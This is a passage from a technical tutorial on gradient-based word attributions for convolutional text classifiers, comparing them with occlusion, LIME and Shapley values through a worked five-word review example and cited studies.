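Jacovi and colleagues also score each word inside a window. They call each position in the window a slot, and a slot's score is the amount its word adds to the filter's response. In "great cast", the slot scores for filter A are 2 for "great" and 0.5 for "cast".

Slot scores also reveal what a filter avoids. In a network for product reviews, one filter behaved as follows:

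| Window | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

"Good" scores 2.8 in both windows, but "not" subtracts 3.4 and the total falls below the filter's threshold. Jacovi and colleagues call such windows negative n-grams. They find them by taking a window with a strong response and searching for weak windows that differ from it by one word. Some are weak only because a word like "limited" has replaced a word like "useful". The more interesting ones, such as "is not good", would pass the threshold without a strongly negative slot.

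Windows in which a word lowers the filter's response are easy to miss in a gradient map. If "not" lowers the response so far that max pooling picks another window, "not" gets a gradient of zero through that filter, like other evidence that max pooling discards. The slot scores of the discarded window still show that "not" lowered the response, so Jacovi and colleagues suggest marking negative n-grams in explanations.

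Networks can also detect negation directly. Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters that responded to "not good" in "this is not good", then searched about 4,000 other sentences for ones whose classification relied on the same filters. Many contained negations or weakened praise, though a few had no obvious connection. The filters they found for "not bad" were more consistent. A classifier can therefore handle "not good" by suppressing a positive filter, activating a negative one, or both. A saliency map is likely to show only the negative filter's response.

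A filter can detect more than one kind of phrase. When Jacovi and colleagues grouped the windows of a filter trained on Yelp reviews by their slot scores, 83% resembled "was super intriguing" and 17% began with "go wrong". The second group makes sense because Yelp reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong". Labelling the filter by its strongest window alone would have hidden one of these groups. The strongest window in real text also usually scores well below the filter's maximum. In the product-review network, the best natural windows scored 30% less on average than the best combinations of words from the whole vocabulary, because those combinations rarely or never occur.

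### When gradients are unnecessary

If a single linear layer follows max pooling, filter $j$ contributes $v_{cj}\,p_j$ to the score for class $c$, and a program only has to record which window each filter's maximum came from. A backward pass would give the same values.

In *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) compute contributions by setting to zero every response that max pooling discarded, multiplying the rest by the final layer's weights, and dividing each result among the words in the window. A word's share is its slot score divided by the response without the bias. With a bias of −0.5 on filter A, this gives "great" 1.6 and "cast" 0.4, the same values as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

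The agreement ends if a filter has a positive bias, and the division can then become unstable. Suppose two words have slot scores of 3 and −2.9 and the bias is 1. The response is 1.1, but the slot scores sum to only 0.1. Dividing by that sum gives the words 30 and −29 times the response, or 33 and −31.9. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline would give them 3 and −2.9. Cheng and colleagues switch to equal shares if the denominator is extremely small, but this doesn't help with values like 0.1. It is simpler to report each slot score times the class weight and list the bias separately.

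Gradients are necessary if a hidden layer comes between pooling and output, as in the networks of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni and of Dhamdhere and colleagues. A filter's effect then depends on which hidden units are active, so it can vary between texts and no fixed weight describes it. Gradients are also useful if several convolutional layers come before pooling. In the networks of Yuan and colleagues, the final layer's weights give exact contributions for positions in the last feature map, but each of those positions covers 13 or 17 words. Positions in the first layer cover only five words each, and scoring them requires carrying the gradient back through the layers in between.

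## How gradient rankings go wrong on text

A gradient ranking can mislead readers even when the program computes every gradient correctly. Some causes lie in max pooling, some in how embeddings represent words, and some in the networks themselves. Readers can reproduce most of them by hand with the phrase "great cast superb but slow".

### Redundant evidence

Filter A pools "great cast", so "superb" scores zero even though its window had nearly as high an activation. If we set "great" to zero, filter A pools "superb but" instead, and gradient × input for "superb" rises from 0 to 1.8.

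The usual symptom is that removing the top-ranked word changes the score much less than its attribution suggests. Words with zero attribution can still matter. For example, removing "superb" leaves the score at 1.3 and removing "great" lowers it by 0.45, but removing both lowers it by 2.0, to −0.7, which makes the review negative. A long review that praises a film in several ways probably contains many such pairs.

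The sparse maps that max pooling produces are easier to read, which Arras and colleagues count as an advantage. But some of that sparsity comes from leaving out the next-highest activations.

The remedy that needs the least computation is to list each filter's runner-up window and how far its response fell below the winner's. The forward pass has already computed these responses, so making the list takes almost no extra work. For filter A, it would show "superb but", 0.45 below the winner. With 300 filters the list gets long, though, and it doesn't show what happens when several filters switch windows at once.

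Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, offer a more thorough remedy. They look for sufficient input subsets, small sets of words that keep the output at or above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. The search masks one word at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal leaves the output highest. It then restores words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form one subset, and the search repeats on the remaining words.

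With a threshold of 0.5 for the class score and zeros as the mask, the search first finds "great", which scores 2.0 on its own. It then finds "superb", which scores 1.8, among the other four words. The remaining words, "cast", "but" and "slow", score −0.7 together, so the search stops. The review therefore contains two separate reasons for a positive label. Carter and colleagues show that the search finds all the groups when the output is the largest of several functions of different words, as long as each group passes the threshold and needs all its words to do so. A single filter with max pooling fits this description if the relevant windows don't overlap.

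But the subsets don't replace a ranking. They contain only evidence for the class, so "slow" never appears in them, and "cast" is missing although it supplied 0.5. The search is also slow, because finding the first subset in a text of $p$ words takes $p(p+1)/2$ forward passes. That is 15 for the five-word review but 80,200 for a 400-word review. Most of those passes run the network on heavily masked texts, which are unlike anything in its training data.

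### Credit for neighbouring words

In one film review that Hechtlinger analyzed, "ape" had the largest gradient of any word, in the phrase "ape was outstanding". Hechtlinger suggests that "was outstanding" is the real reason. The gradient formula supports this because it includes the filter's weights for each position in the window but not the word's own embedding. Any word in the same position would get the same gradient, as long as pooling still selected that window for the filter.

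Suppose we replace "cast" with "film", whose embedding is (0, 0.2). Filter A still pools the opening window, where its response is now 2.1. "Film" has the same gradient norm as "cast", 0.5, although it contributes only 0.1 to the response and "cast" contributed 0.5.

The typical symptom is a neutral word that ranks near the top of the list and is next to a strongly worded one in the text. Another example, from Hechtlinger's negative review, is "becomes", which is one of the four top-ranked words and comes just before "painfully dull". Hechtlinger's list always shows the ranked word followed by the next two, which leaves some uncertainty about the window the filter pooled. A filter of width 3 could also have pooled a window in which "ape" came second or last, and the words that explain its gradient would then come before it.

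Gradient × input largely fixes this because it accounts for what each word supplied. The slot scores of Jacovi and colleagues do too. One of their filters pooled "perfectly . very" from a review of an electronic product, with slot scores of 4.13, 0.45 and −0.01, so "perfectly" gets nearly all the credit.

But a neighbouring word with a small share can still affect which window is pooled. "Cast" supplies only 0.5 in the five-word review, yet without it the opening window would score 2.0 and lose to "superb but". Dividing the score among words also makes little sense for phrases such as "not bad", where the combination matters. It is often better to show the pooled window as a whole and shade the words inside it by their shares. This is harder in networks with several convolutional layers, because a position in a higher layer combines words that are further apart.

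### Evidence against the class

A norm has no sign, so a map of gradient norms shades "slow" almost the same as "great". Readers may notice the problem when an insult appears among the reasons for a positive label. They are less likely to notice it in topic classification, where it is often unclear which words should count against a class.

The lowest squared gradients are mostly exact zeros, so the bottom of the ranking contains words that no filter used rather than evidence against the class. Arras and colleagues deleted words from documents that their CNNs had misclassified, starting with those that scored lowest for the correct class. When they ranked the words by LRP, which keeps the sign, accuracy rose as the misleading words were removed. Deleting words in order of squared gradient had less effect than deleting them at random.

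A signed score solves this but can understate a word's influence when its positive and negative contributions cancel. If a word adds 1.0 to the score through one filter and subtracts 0.9 through another, its total is 0.1, and it looks on a map as if it hardly matters. Reporting the positive and negative contributions separately avoids the problem but requires two numbers per word.

Whether to use the signed score also depends on the network. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tested four transformers on four datasets by removing words in order of attribution until the prediction changed. In most cases, gradient × input did much worse than the norm. Gradient × input probably works better on text CNNs because they are close to linear, so the choice for one kind of network should not be based on results from the other.

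### No word lies a small step away

A derivative describes a tiny change, but a real edit replaces one embedding with another that may be far away. For a swap that changes the embedding from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, the first-order estimate of the change in the score is $g_i \cdot (x_i' - x_i)$. Here is how it compares with the actual change for some swaps in the five-word review:

| Swap | New embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
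|---|---|---|---|
| slow → unhurried | (−0.1, 0) | +1.12 | +1.12 |
| great → good | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.45 |
| superb → flawless | (2.6, 0) | 0 | +0.35 |
| great → dreadful | (−2, 0) | −4 | −0.45 |

The estimate is exact for "unhurried" because both filters keep the same windows. "Good" makes filter A switch to "superb but", which limits the drop in score. "Flawless" also makes filter A switch, and the score rises even though the gradient at "superb" was zero. Filter B can't detect "dreadful" because it responds only to the second word of a window, and "dreadful" is the first word of the review. The only change that affects the score is therefore the loss of "great".

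The gradient norm measures the slope in the steepest direction, but the vocabulary may have no suitable word in that direction. A word can therefore have a large norm even though no sensible replacement for it would change the prediction.

A gradient estimate that is too large or too small can still be useful for ranking words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradient × input to decide which word of a text to remove, and reported that it chose the same words as trying every removal. Their networks were not CNNs, and they needed only the least important word each time.

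The direct check is to swap words and rerun the network, which takes one forward pass per swap. The result depends on the list of replacements. Choosing the nearest embeddings is risky, because in the ready-made embeddings Kim used, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". Even with a good list, a swap measures only the difference between two words. Replacing "great" with "good" tests how much the stronger praise matters rather than how much any praise matters.

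### Unknown words and shifted embeddings

Pretrained embeddings do not cover every name, misspelling or new expression. Arras and colleagues, like many others, initialize the missing words as zero vectors. If a word's embedding is still zero when it reaches the network, gradient × input gives the word a score of zero, however large the gradient is, so the word appears blank on the saliency map.

The zero score is correct in that a zero vector adds nothing to any filter's response, but the unknown word still occupies a place in the text. If a reviewer writes an actor's unknown name between "great" and "cast", filter A no longer has both words in one window. It gets 2.0 from "great" and the name, so it pools "superb but" at 2.05 instead, and the class score falls from 1.3 to 0.85. The name caused the whole change but still scores zero. To find such effects, we have to delete the unknown word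 from the text and rerun the network. If all unknown words share one trained embedding, their scores can be non-zero, but those scores describe unknown words in general, not the particular name.

Normalisation makes zeros harder to interpret. If we subtract the review's average embedding, (0.46, 0.3), from every embedding, a zero vector represents an average word instead of an absent one. An unknown word whose embedding was zero becomes (−0.46, −0.3) and could get a non-zero score.

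Arras and colleagues set unknown words to zero, then subtracted the mean of the training data and divided by its standard deviation. Later, they deleted words by setting them to zero in the network's input, which in effect replaced each with an average word. Unknown and deleted words were therefore different inputs unless the mean happened to be zero. This is easy to miss, though the difference may well have been small. An average word is not necessarily a worse substitute than zero. Carter and colleagues preferred averages as masks because zeros affected their networks' predictions more.

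The subtraction also changes the scores of ordinary words, because gradient × input depends on where the zero vector lies. To add the same vector $m$ to every embedding without changing the filter responses, we change each bias to

$$b' = b - \sum_{k=1}^{h} w_k \cdot m$$

Gradient × input then becomes $g_i \cdot x_i + g_i \cdot m$. Subtracting the average means setting $m$ to (−0.46, −0.3). "Great" falls from 2 to 1.54, "cast" falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and "slow" goes from −1.2 to −1.57. "Slow" now ranks first by absolute value, although the network gives each text the same score as before.

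*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* calls a method input-invariant if its maps stay the same under a shift of this kind. In its experiment with shifted images of digits, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value, because that value shifts with the data, but failed again when the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant.

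The paper also shows that someone could exploit this deliberately. In its example, a shift calculated for the purpose turns a digit's gradient × input map into a drawing of a cat. The shift is small enough that the digit remains visible, and the network's predictions don't change. This requires a different shift for every pixel, which the network can absorb because its first layer has separate weights for each one. A text filter has one bias for all positions, so it can only absorb a shift that is the same for every word. Such a shift can still change the ranking, as "slow" shows, and the change would be harder to notice than a drawing of a cat.

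Normalising the data before attribution removes a constant shift, although the paper warns that other transformations could still cause trouble. In a text CNN, using the average embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients also cancels a constant shift. The simplest precaution is to check what a zero vector represents at the point where the program multiplies by the gradient.

### Padding that wins a filter

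Max pooling treats windows that contain padding like any others, so it can select one when no window of real words gives a strong response. Jacovi and colleagues show this in a small network with ten filters of width 3. For a positive product review, three of the ten pooled windows included padding. One filter's pooled window was two padding symbols followed by "my", with slot scores of 0.7, 1.65 and 0.16, so padding contributed 2.35 of the total 2.51.

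A map that shows only real words leaves out most of that response. The visible attributions then don't add up to the score, even after we account for the biases, or the first or last word of the text gets credit that is hard to explain. If padding has an all-zero embedding, gradient × input gives it zero attribution, and a window made only of padding produces a response exactly equal to the filter's bias. The padding then affects the score without appearing in any word's attribution.

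A quick test is to run the same text with and without padding. In a one-layer network, only the first $h$ padding symbols at each end can matter for a filter of width $h$, because any more just repeat a window that contains only padding.

Excluding windows with padding from the pooling step also removes useful information. If a zero vector preceded the review, "dreadful" would be the second word of a window, and filter B would respond to it. A window with padding can also mark where a text begins or ends, which a network may have learned to use. Excluding padding only when computing the map is worse, because the map then describes a different network from the one that made the prediction. The per-filter thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues remove many weak windows with padding, but they can also discard evidence that contributed to the prediction. Keeping padding on the map and labeling it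 gives a more accurate account of a single prediction.

### Small edits and retraining

If we change "great" to "fine", whose embedding is (1.5, 0), filter A's response to the opening window falls from 2.5 to 2.0, just low enough for "superb but" to become the filter's highest-scoring window. The review is still classified as positive, with a score of 0.85, but "fine" and "cast" now have zero attribution and "superb" has 1.8. The class score changes gradually as we weaken "great", but the attribution map changes abruptly when the filter's top window switches.

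Feng and colleagues found similar jumps in question answering. They removed the least important word from a question, recomputed the importance of the remaining words, and repeated the process. "Advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. They attribute the jumps to second-order sensitivity, their term for the way a small edit can greatly change the gradient while hardly changing the output. In a text CNN, such jumps happen when a filter pools a different window or turns on or off.

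Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for such edits. Their program finds the words whose removal changes the map most, tries synonyms for each, and keeps the synonym that changes the map most without changing the predicted class. They tested gradient maps and integrated gradients on five datasets with six kinds of network, including a CNN, and found all of them vulnerable. In one news story, a few replacements lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions to −0.07, while the network's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

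One edit in that example, however, replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which are not synonyms, so a faithful map might well change. The attack also looks for the worst case, which ordinary rewording may rarely reach. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) replaces up to half the words and finds that the maps drift gradually from the original as more words are replaced.

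Retraining can have the same effect as rewording. Suppose another training run gives filter A the weights (0, −0.5) for the second word instead of (0, 0.5). "Great cast" now scores 1.5 and "superb but" scores 1.55. The new network still classifies the review as positive, with a score of 0.35, but "superb" now receives credit and "great" receives none.

Zafar and colleagues measured how often this happens with transformers. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder, then compared the top-ranked quarter of the words in texts that both classified alike. With the gradient norm, an average of 68% of the words on at least one list were on both, which means that lists of equal length share about four words in five. With integrated gradients, the average was 56%.

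More worryingly, the norm's overlap between trained classifiers and controls with untrained top layers was 69%, no lower than between two trained classifiers. This suggests that the maps reflected the pretrained encoder more than what the top layers had learned about the task. It does not mean that the maps were unrelated to the network, because the controls kept that encoder, which already distinguishes important words from unimportant ones to some extent.

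Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundant evidence is one cause of the differences between runs, since each network can rely on different words in a review with several words of praise. Max pooling makes this especially likely in a CNN. Two networks that rely on different words can both have faithful maps, because they are different functions even though they assign the same labels to most texts. Carter and colleagues found a similar difference between an LSTM and a CNN trained on the same beer reviews, where the words sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

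Differences in rankings between training runs are mainly a problem for people who want to learn about the task or the language rather than one particular network. They can train several networks and report only the words that rank highly in most of them. This takes several times as much computation, and the result does not explain any single prediction.

In *More Than Words* (2021), rankings of whole sentences usually agreed better between training runs than rankings of words did, though there were exceptions, including one dataset where word rankings were more stable. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares ten BERT models trained from different starting values and finds gradient methods less consistent than its own method, which tracks how the layers mix information from different words.

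Gradient methods may be steadier on CNNs. Atanasova and colleagues included a CNN in their comparison and found that gradient methods scored high on rationale consistency, which measures whether networks that process a text similarly also get similar saliency maps. On two of their three datasets, explanation methods in general scored best on the CNN.

Gradient rankings can go wrong in networks that nobody has tampered with, but a developer can also deliberately train a model to have misleading gradients while barely changing its predictions.

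### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues also tested the bottom of the ranking, using a procedure called input reduction. It repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient × input and recomputes the gradients, for as long as the prediction stays the same. If the ranking is good, the last words left should be the ones that matter. To find the shortest possible texts, they also tried removing other low-ranked words, keeping up to five alternatives at each step.

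The experiments covered three tasks and shortened one of the two inputs in each. They shortened the question in SQuAD, where a network finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in VQA, where it answers a question about an image. In SNLI, where a network classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the second sentence. People then received 200 examples per task that the networks had got right.

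| Task | Words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradicts | | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The networks gave the same answers on the reduced texts as on the originals, often with about the same confidence. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people compared the reduced texts with randomly shortened ones, they showed little preference for either on most tasks.

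Feng and colleagues mainly blame the networks, which are overconfident on fragments that support no answer. In a question about where the Broncos practised, the first word removed was "Broncos", which left a question no person could have answered. The ranking correctly showed that the network hardly needed the word. But a ranking computed for the full text is a poor guide to what will happen after several removals, just as the separate effects of removing "great" and "superb" do not predict the effect of removing both.

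One remedy was to continue training the networks with an extra term that rewards uncertainty on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. People could then answer 51.6% of them, up from 31.7%. Training on randomly shortened texts did not help, so the choice of removed words mattered.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, questioned whether overconfidence is the main reason models keep their predictions on heavily shortened inputs. If it were, pretrained transformers should do better, because other research had found their confidence more reliable. But SQuAD questions could still be cut to an average of 2.32 words for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, another transformer, without changing the model's answer. BERT was more confident on the reduced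 question than on the original in 85% of cases.

Reduced questions from networks with different starting values overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for randomly shortened ones, so the remaining words were not random. The reduced questions also worked across datasets. On average, a network trained on one dataset performed much better on questions that another network had reduced than on randomly shortened ones, closing 46.6% of the gap between randomly shortened and full questions. The remaining words are therefore unlikely to be just quirks of one dataset.

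Longpre and colleagues also tested a version of the remedy. The change made the reduced questions longer and easier for people to understand, but average performance on other datasets fell by 2.7 points. They conclude that some words that look meaningless to people may be useful signals. The effect on performance varied a lot between datasets, so this is better evidence that the remedy doesn't improve networks in general than that it harms them.

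None of these experiments shows what happens in a text CNN. Feng and colleagues used LSTMs to process language. They report similar results for sentiment analysis, where there is only one input, but give no figures. In the five-word review, input reduction removes "slow" first, then "but" and "superb", which have zero attribution, and then "cast". This leaves "great", a sensible result for a positive review. If we pad that word with a zero vector, the score is 2.0, and the probability has risen from 0.79 to 0.88 because input reduction removed the only criticism first.

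Carter and colleagues found something similar with beer reviews. The sufficient subsets for their text CNN were often just one or two words, such as "delicious" or "very nice". These make sense as praise, but they are not specific to aroma, which the network was supposed to rate. So a text CNN can base its decision on very little text, and the words left after reduction can reveal a real weakness even if they look more reasonable than "did".

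Convolutional networks can stay confident even when people can't recognise anything in the input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found this in image CNNs with 95% of the image masked. Combining the predictions of several networks reduced the problem, as did randomly hiding parts of the input during training.

Any text classifier assigns some class even to an empty text, because its biases still produce scores. Input reduction can therefore remove every word from a text of that class without changing the label. Something similar probably happens in SQuAD, where 40% of the reduced questions that Longpre and colleagues examined were empty. It is worth running a text CNN on an empty text before using input reduction, to see which class it predicts.

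## Comparing a gradient ranking with occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values alter the text, rerun the network and compare the outputs. They need no gradients, so they are an obvious check on a gradient ranking. They differ mainly in which altered texts they use, and that choice determines whether a word like "superb" gets any credit.

### Occlusion and omission

Occlusion replaces one word with the baseline, reruns the network and records how far the class score drops. Repeating this for every word in a text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ forward passes, including one for the original text. Omission instead deletes the word and closes the gap. For "great cast superb but slow", both methods give the removal effects from the first section: 0.45 for "great" and "cast", −1.2 for "slow" and 0 for the other two words.

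Unlike gradient × input, occlusion can detect words that stop a filter from pooling a window. In the example from Jacovi and colleagues, "is not good" scored only 1.7 because "not" subtracted 3.4. Suppose another window scores 3, so the filter pools that one instead. Replacing "not" with zeros raises the score of its window to 5.1, which increases the pooled response by 2.1.

Removing one word at a time still misses redundant evidence. Poerner and colleagues also removed runs of three and seven words. A word's score is then the average change over all the runs that contain it. With runs of two, the five-word review gives:

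| Words occluded | Drop in the class score |
|---|---|
| great cast | 0.45 |
| cast superb | 0.5 |
| superb but | 0 |
| but slow | −1.2 |

"Superb" now gets 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0, but most of this comes from "cast". Removing "cast" alone lowers the score by 0.45, and removing "superb" too lowers it by only another 0.05. "But" gets −0.6, all of it from "slow". Removing longer runs of words detects more redundancy but also spreads more credit between neighbours. Occluding the first three words together removes both words of praise, and the score falls by 2.25. In a real review, two such words may be fifty words apart, too far for a run of seven to cover both. Poerner and colleagues attribute the uneven results of occlusion to this problem. In their pointing test on a two-class CNN, occlusion did worse than choosing a word at random unless it removed seven words at a time.

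### LIME and LIMSSE

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, removes many words at once and works out their separate effects by regression:

1. Make many versions of the text, each with a random set of words removed or masked.
2. Run the network on each version.
3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which words are present.
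5. Use each word's coefficient as its attribution.

The cost is one forward pass per version, and 1,000 versions is a common choice.

The five-word review has only 32 versions, so we can use them all. With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average score of the 16 versions that contain it minus the average score of the 16 that don't. This gives "great" 1.14, "cast" 0.34, "superb" 0.81, "but" 0.10 and "slow" −1.2. "Superb" has a positive coefficient because it usually determines filter A's response in the half of the versions that lack "great".

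If the weights in step 3 fall off so steeply that only the full review and the versions with one word missing count, the coefficients become the occlusion values and the coefficient for "superb" drops to zero. A LIME score therefore means little unless we know how the program weighted the versions. The linear model can also fit badly. With equal weights, it predicts 1.68 for the full review, which actually scores 1.3.

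Randomly removing words leaves fragments that no one would write, and word order matters to a CNN. Poerner and colleagues therefore developed LIMSSE, which runs the network on 3,000 substrings of one to six words drawn from the text and fits a linear model to the results. One version uses only the predicted class of each substring. In tests by Poerner and colleagues, two other versions, which fit the class score or the probability, consistently did better, so the numerical output is worth using where it is available. LIMSSE cannot find effects that span more than six words. This matters little for effects within a filter's window, but LIMSSE never tests two distant words of praise together.

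### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a text, start with every word replaced by the baseline, restore the words one at a time in random order, and record how much the score changes as each word returns. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, write it as an average over sets of words. With $v(T)$ for the output when only the words in $T$ are present,

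$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|=k}}\bigl[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and that of the empty one. For the review, with the class score as the output:

| Word | Gradient × input | Occlusion | LIME, equal weights | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
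| cast | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| slow | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.19 | 1.3 |

Gradient × input and occlusion measure the effect of "superb" only when "great cast" is present and gives the filter its maximum. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which words can be added back. In half of these orders, "superb" returns before "great" and adds 1.68 on average, and in the other half it adds almost nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.84. "Slow" gets −1.2 in every column because filter B's response to it doesn't depend on the other words.

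An explanation of how the network computed 1.3 should leave out "superb", because filter A did not pool the window containing it, but an explanation of what in the review supports a positive label should include the word. The Shapley value gives the second kind of explanation, but it relies on altered reviews that may be unlike anything in the training data.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a forward pass for every subset of the words, or $2^n$ passes. For 400 words, that number has 121 digits, so programs estimate the values by sampling. One approach averages over random orders of the words, each of which takes about $n$ passes. Chen and colleagues warn that such estimates can vary a lot. In the review, the estimate for "superb" has a standard error of about 0.08 with 100 random orders, and reducing this to 0.01 would take about 7,000 orders.

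Kernel SHAP, from a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, draws random subsets $T$ and fits a linear model, like LIME. It uses particular weights,

$$w_T = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}$$

which are largest for nearly full and nearly empty texts. It also makes the linear model match the network exactly on the full text and on the empty one. With all the subsets, its coefficients are the Shapley values, so on the review only the weights separate the last two columns of the table.

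| Method | Forward passes | For 5 words | For 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, plus 1 backward | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion or omission | $n+1$ | 6 | 401 |
| LIME | chosen by the user | 32 covers all | often 1,000 |
| LIMSSE | 3,000, on short texts | 15 covers all | 3,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | about $100n$ | 32 covers all | about 40,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, usual setting | $2n + 2{,}048$ | 32 covers all | 2,848 |

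Actual run times also depend on the network and the software. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, timed three methods on a text CNN that averages each feature map instead of taking its maximum. Integrated gradients took 0.16 seconds per article, LIME with about 1,000 versions of the article took 0.74, and SHAP with only 100 took 1.25. One hundred versions is very few for articles of up to 750 words, because 100 outputs cannot determine hundreds of word scores. On an LSTM, integrated gradients were the slowest, at 24 seconds.

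### Shortcuts for text and for CNNs

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by assuming that a word interacts mainly with its neighbours. L-Shapley uses only subsets of the words within $k$ places of the word being scored, which takes about $2^{2k}n$ passes for the whole text, or 1,600 for 400 words with $k=1$. C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words in that neighbourhood, so it avoids fragments such as "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues prove that the approximation errors are small if distant words are nearly statistically independent of the word being scored, and they test both methods on text CNNs.

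Global max pooling fits this assumption poorly, because windows compete however far apart they are. L-Shapley with $k=1$, applied to the class score of the review, gives "superb" 1.63, nearly twice its exact value. The neighbourhood of "superb" contains only "cast" and "but", so the calculation never includes "great". With $k=2$, the neighbourhood covers the whole review and the value is exact. In a long review, a competing window would usually lie outside any neighbourhood small enough to compute with in practice.

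Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, instead adapted Kernel SHAP to the structure of the CNN. Their method, CNN SHAP, treats the pooled responses as the features to score. It has three steps:

1. Run the network and record each filter's pooled response and the window it came from.
2. Apply Kernel SHAP to the layers after pooling, which gives each filter a score, and assign that score to the filter's window.
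3. Merge identical and overlapping windows, and add up their scores.

The classifier had 150 filters of widths 1, 2 and 3 and was trained on 50,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Merging overlapping windows is useful because several filters often pool the same phrase. In one review, four filters pooled "extremely pleased", and merging their windows gave "am extremely pleased with" a total of 3.749. Some windows make less sense, such as "complained", which counted as positive evidence in a review that said others had complained about the modem.

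The method is fast because it reruns only the last layers, but the window selected for each filter never changes. Applied to the five-word review with an empty text as the baseline, it gives "great cast" 2.5, "but slow" −1.2 and "superb but" 0. These are the same position scores that gradient × activation gives. A method can therefore be called SHAP and still not credit redundant words.

The sampling is also unnecessary in the network that Zhao and colleagues used, because a single linear layer follows pooling. The Shapley value of filter $j$ for the class score is therefore exactly $v_{cj}(p_j - \bar p_j)$, where $\bar p_j$ is the filter's average response in the comparison data. Zhao and colleagues support the sampling with a simulation in which 100 of 1,024 subsets gave nearly the true values, but the simulated function was also linear, which is the easiest case for a method that fits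 a linear model. Kernel SHAP is more useful when a hidden layer follows pooling.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement between two explanations, and turned the answers into six measures. For two methods $a$ and $b$, feature agreement is the share of their top $k$ features that they have in common:

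$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods rank in the same order.

If we rank the words in the review from most positive to most negative, Spearman's correlation between gradient × input and the Shapley values is about 0.82, but the second word is "cast" in one ranking and "superb" in the other. Krishna and colleagues select the top features by absolute value. If we rank the words that way, the correlation is 0.72 and the first word differs, with "great" in one ranking and "slow" in the other. Feature agreement on the top $k$ words is then 0 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$ and 0.67 for $k = 3$,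 so the result for a short text can depend heavily on the choice of $k$.

Rank agreement is a strict measure. It is zero for the top two words because the methods list the same two words in opposite order. It can also be zero when one method puts an extra word at the top of its list, because every other word then moves down a place, even if the rest of the order is identical.

Max pooling in a CNN leaves many words with a score of exactly zero, so it matters how ties are handled. "Superb" and "but" tie under gradient × input, and the correlation of 0.82 was computed by giving each the average of the two ranks they share. Breaking the tie by sorting would give 0.9 or 0.7, depending on which word came first. A top-four list would include one of the two arbitrarily. It is best to average tied ranks and to keep $k$ in a top-$k$ list no larger than the number of words with non-zero scores.

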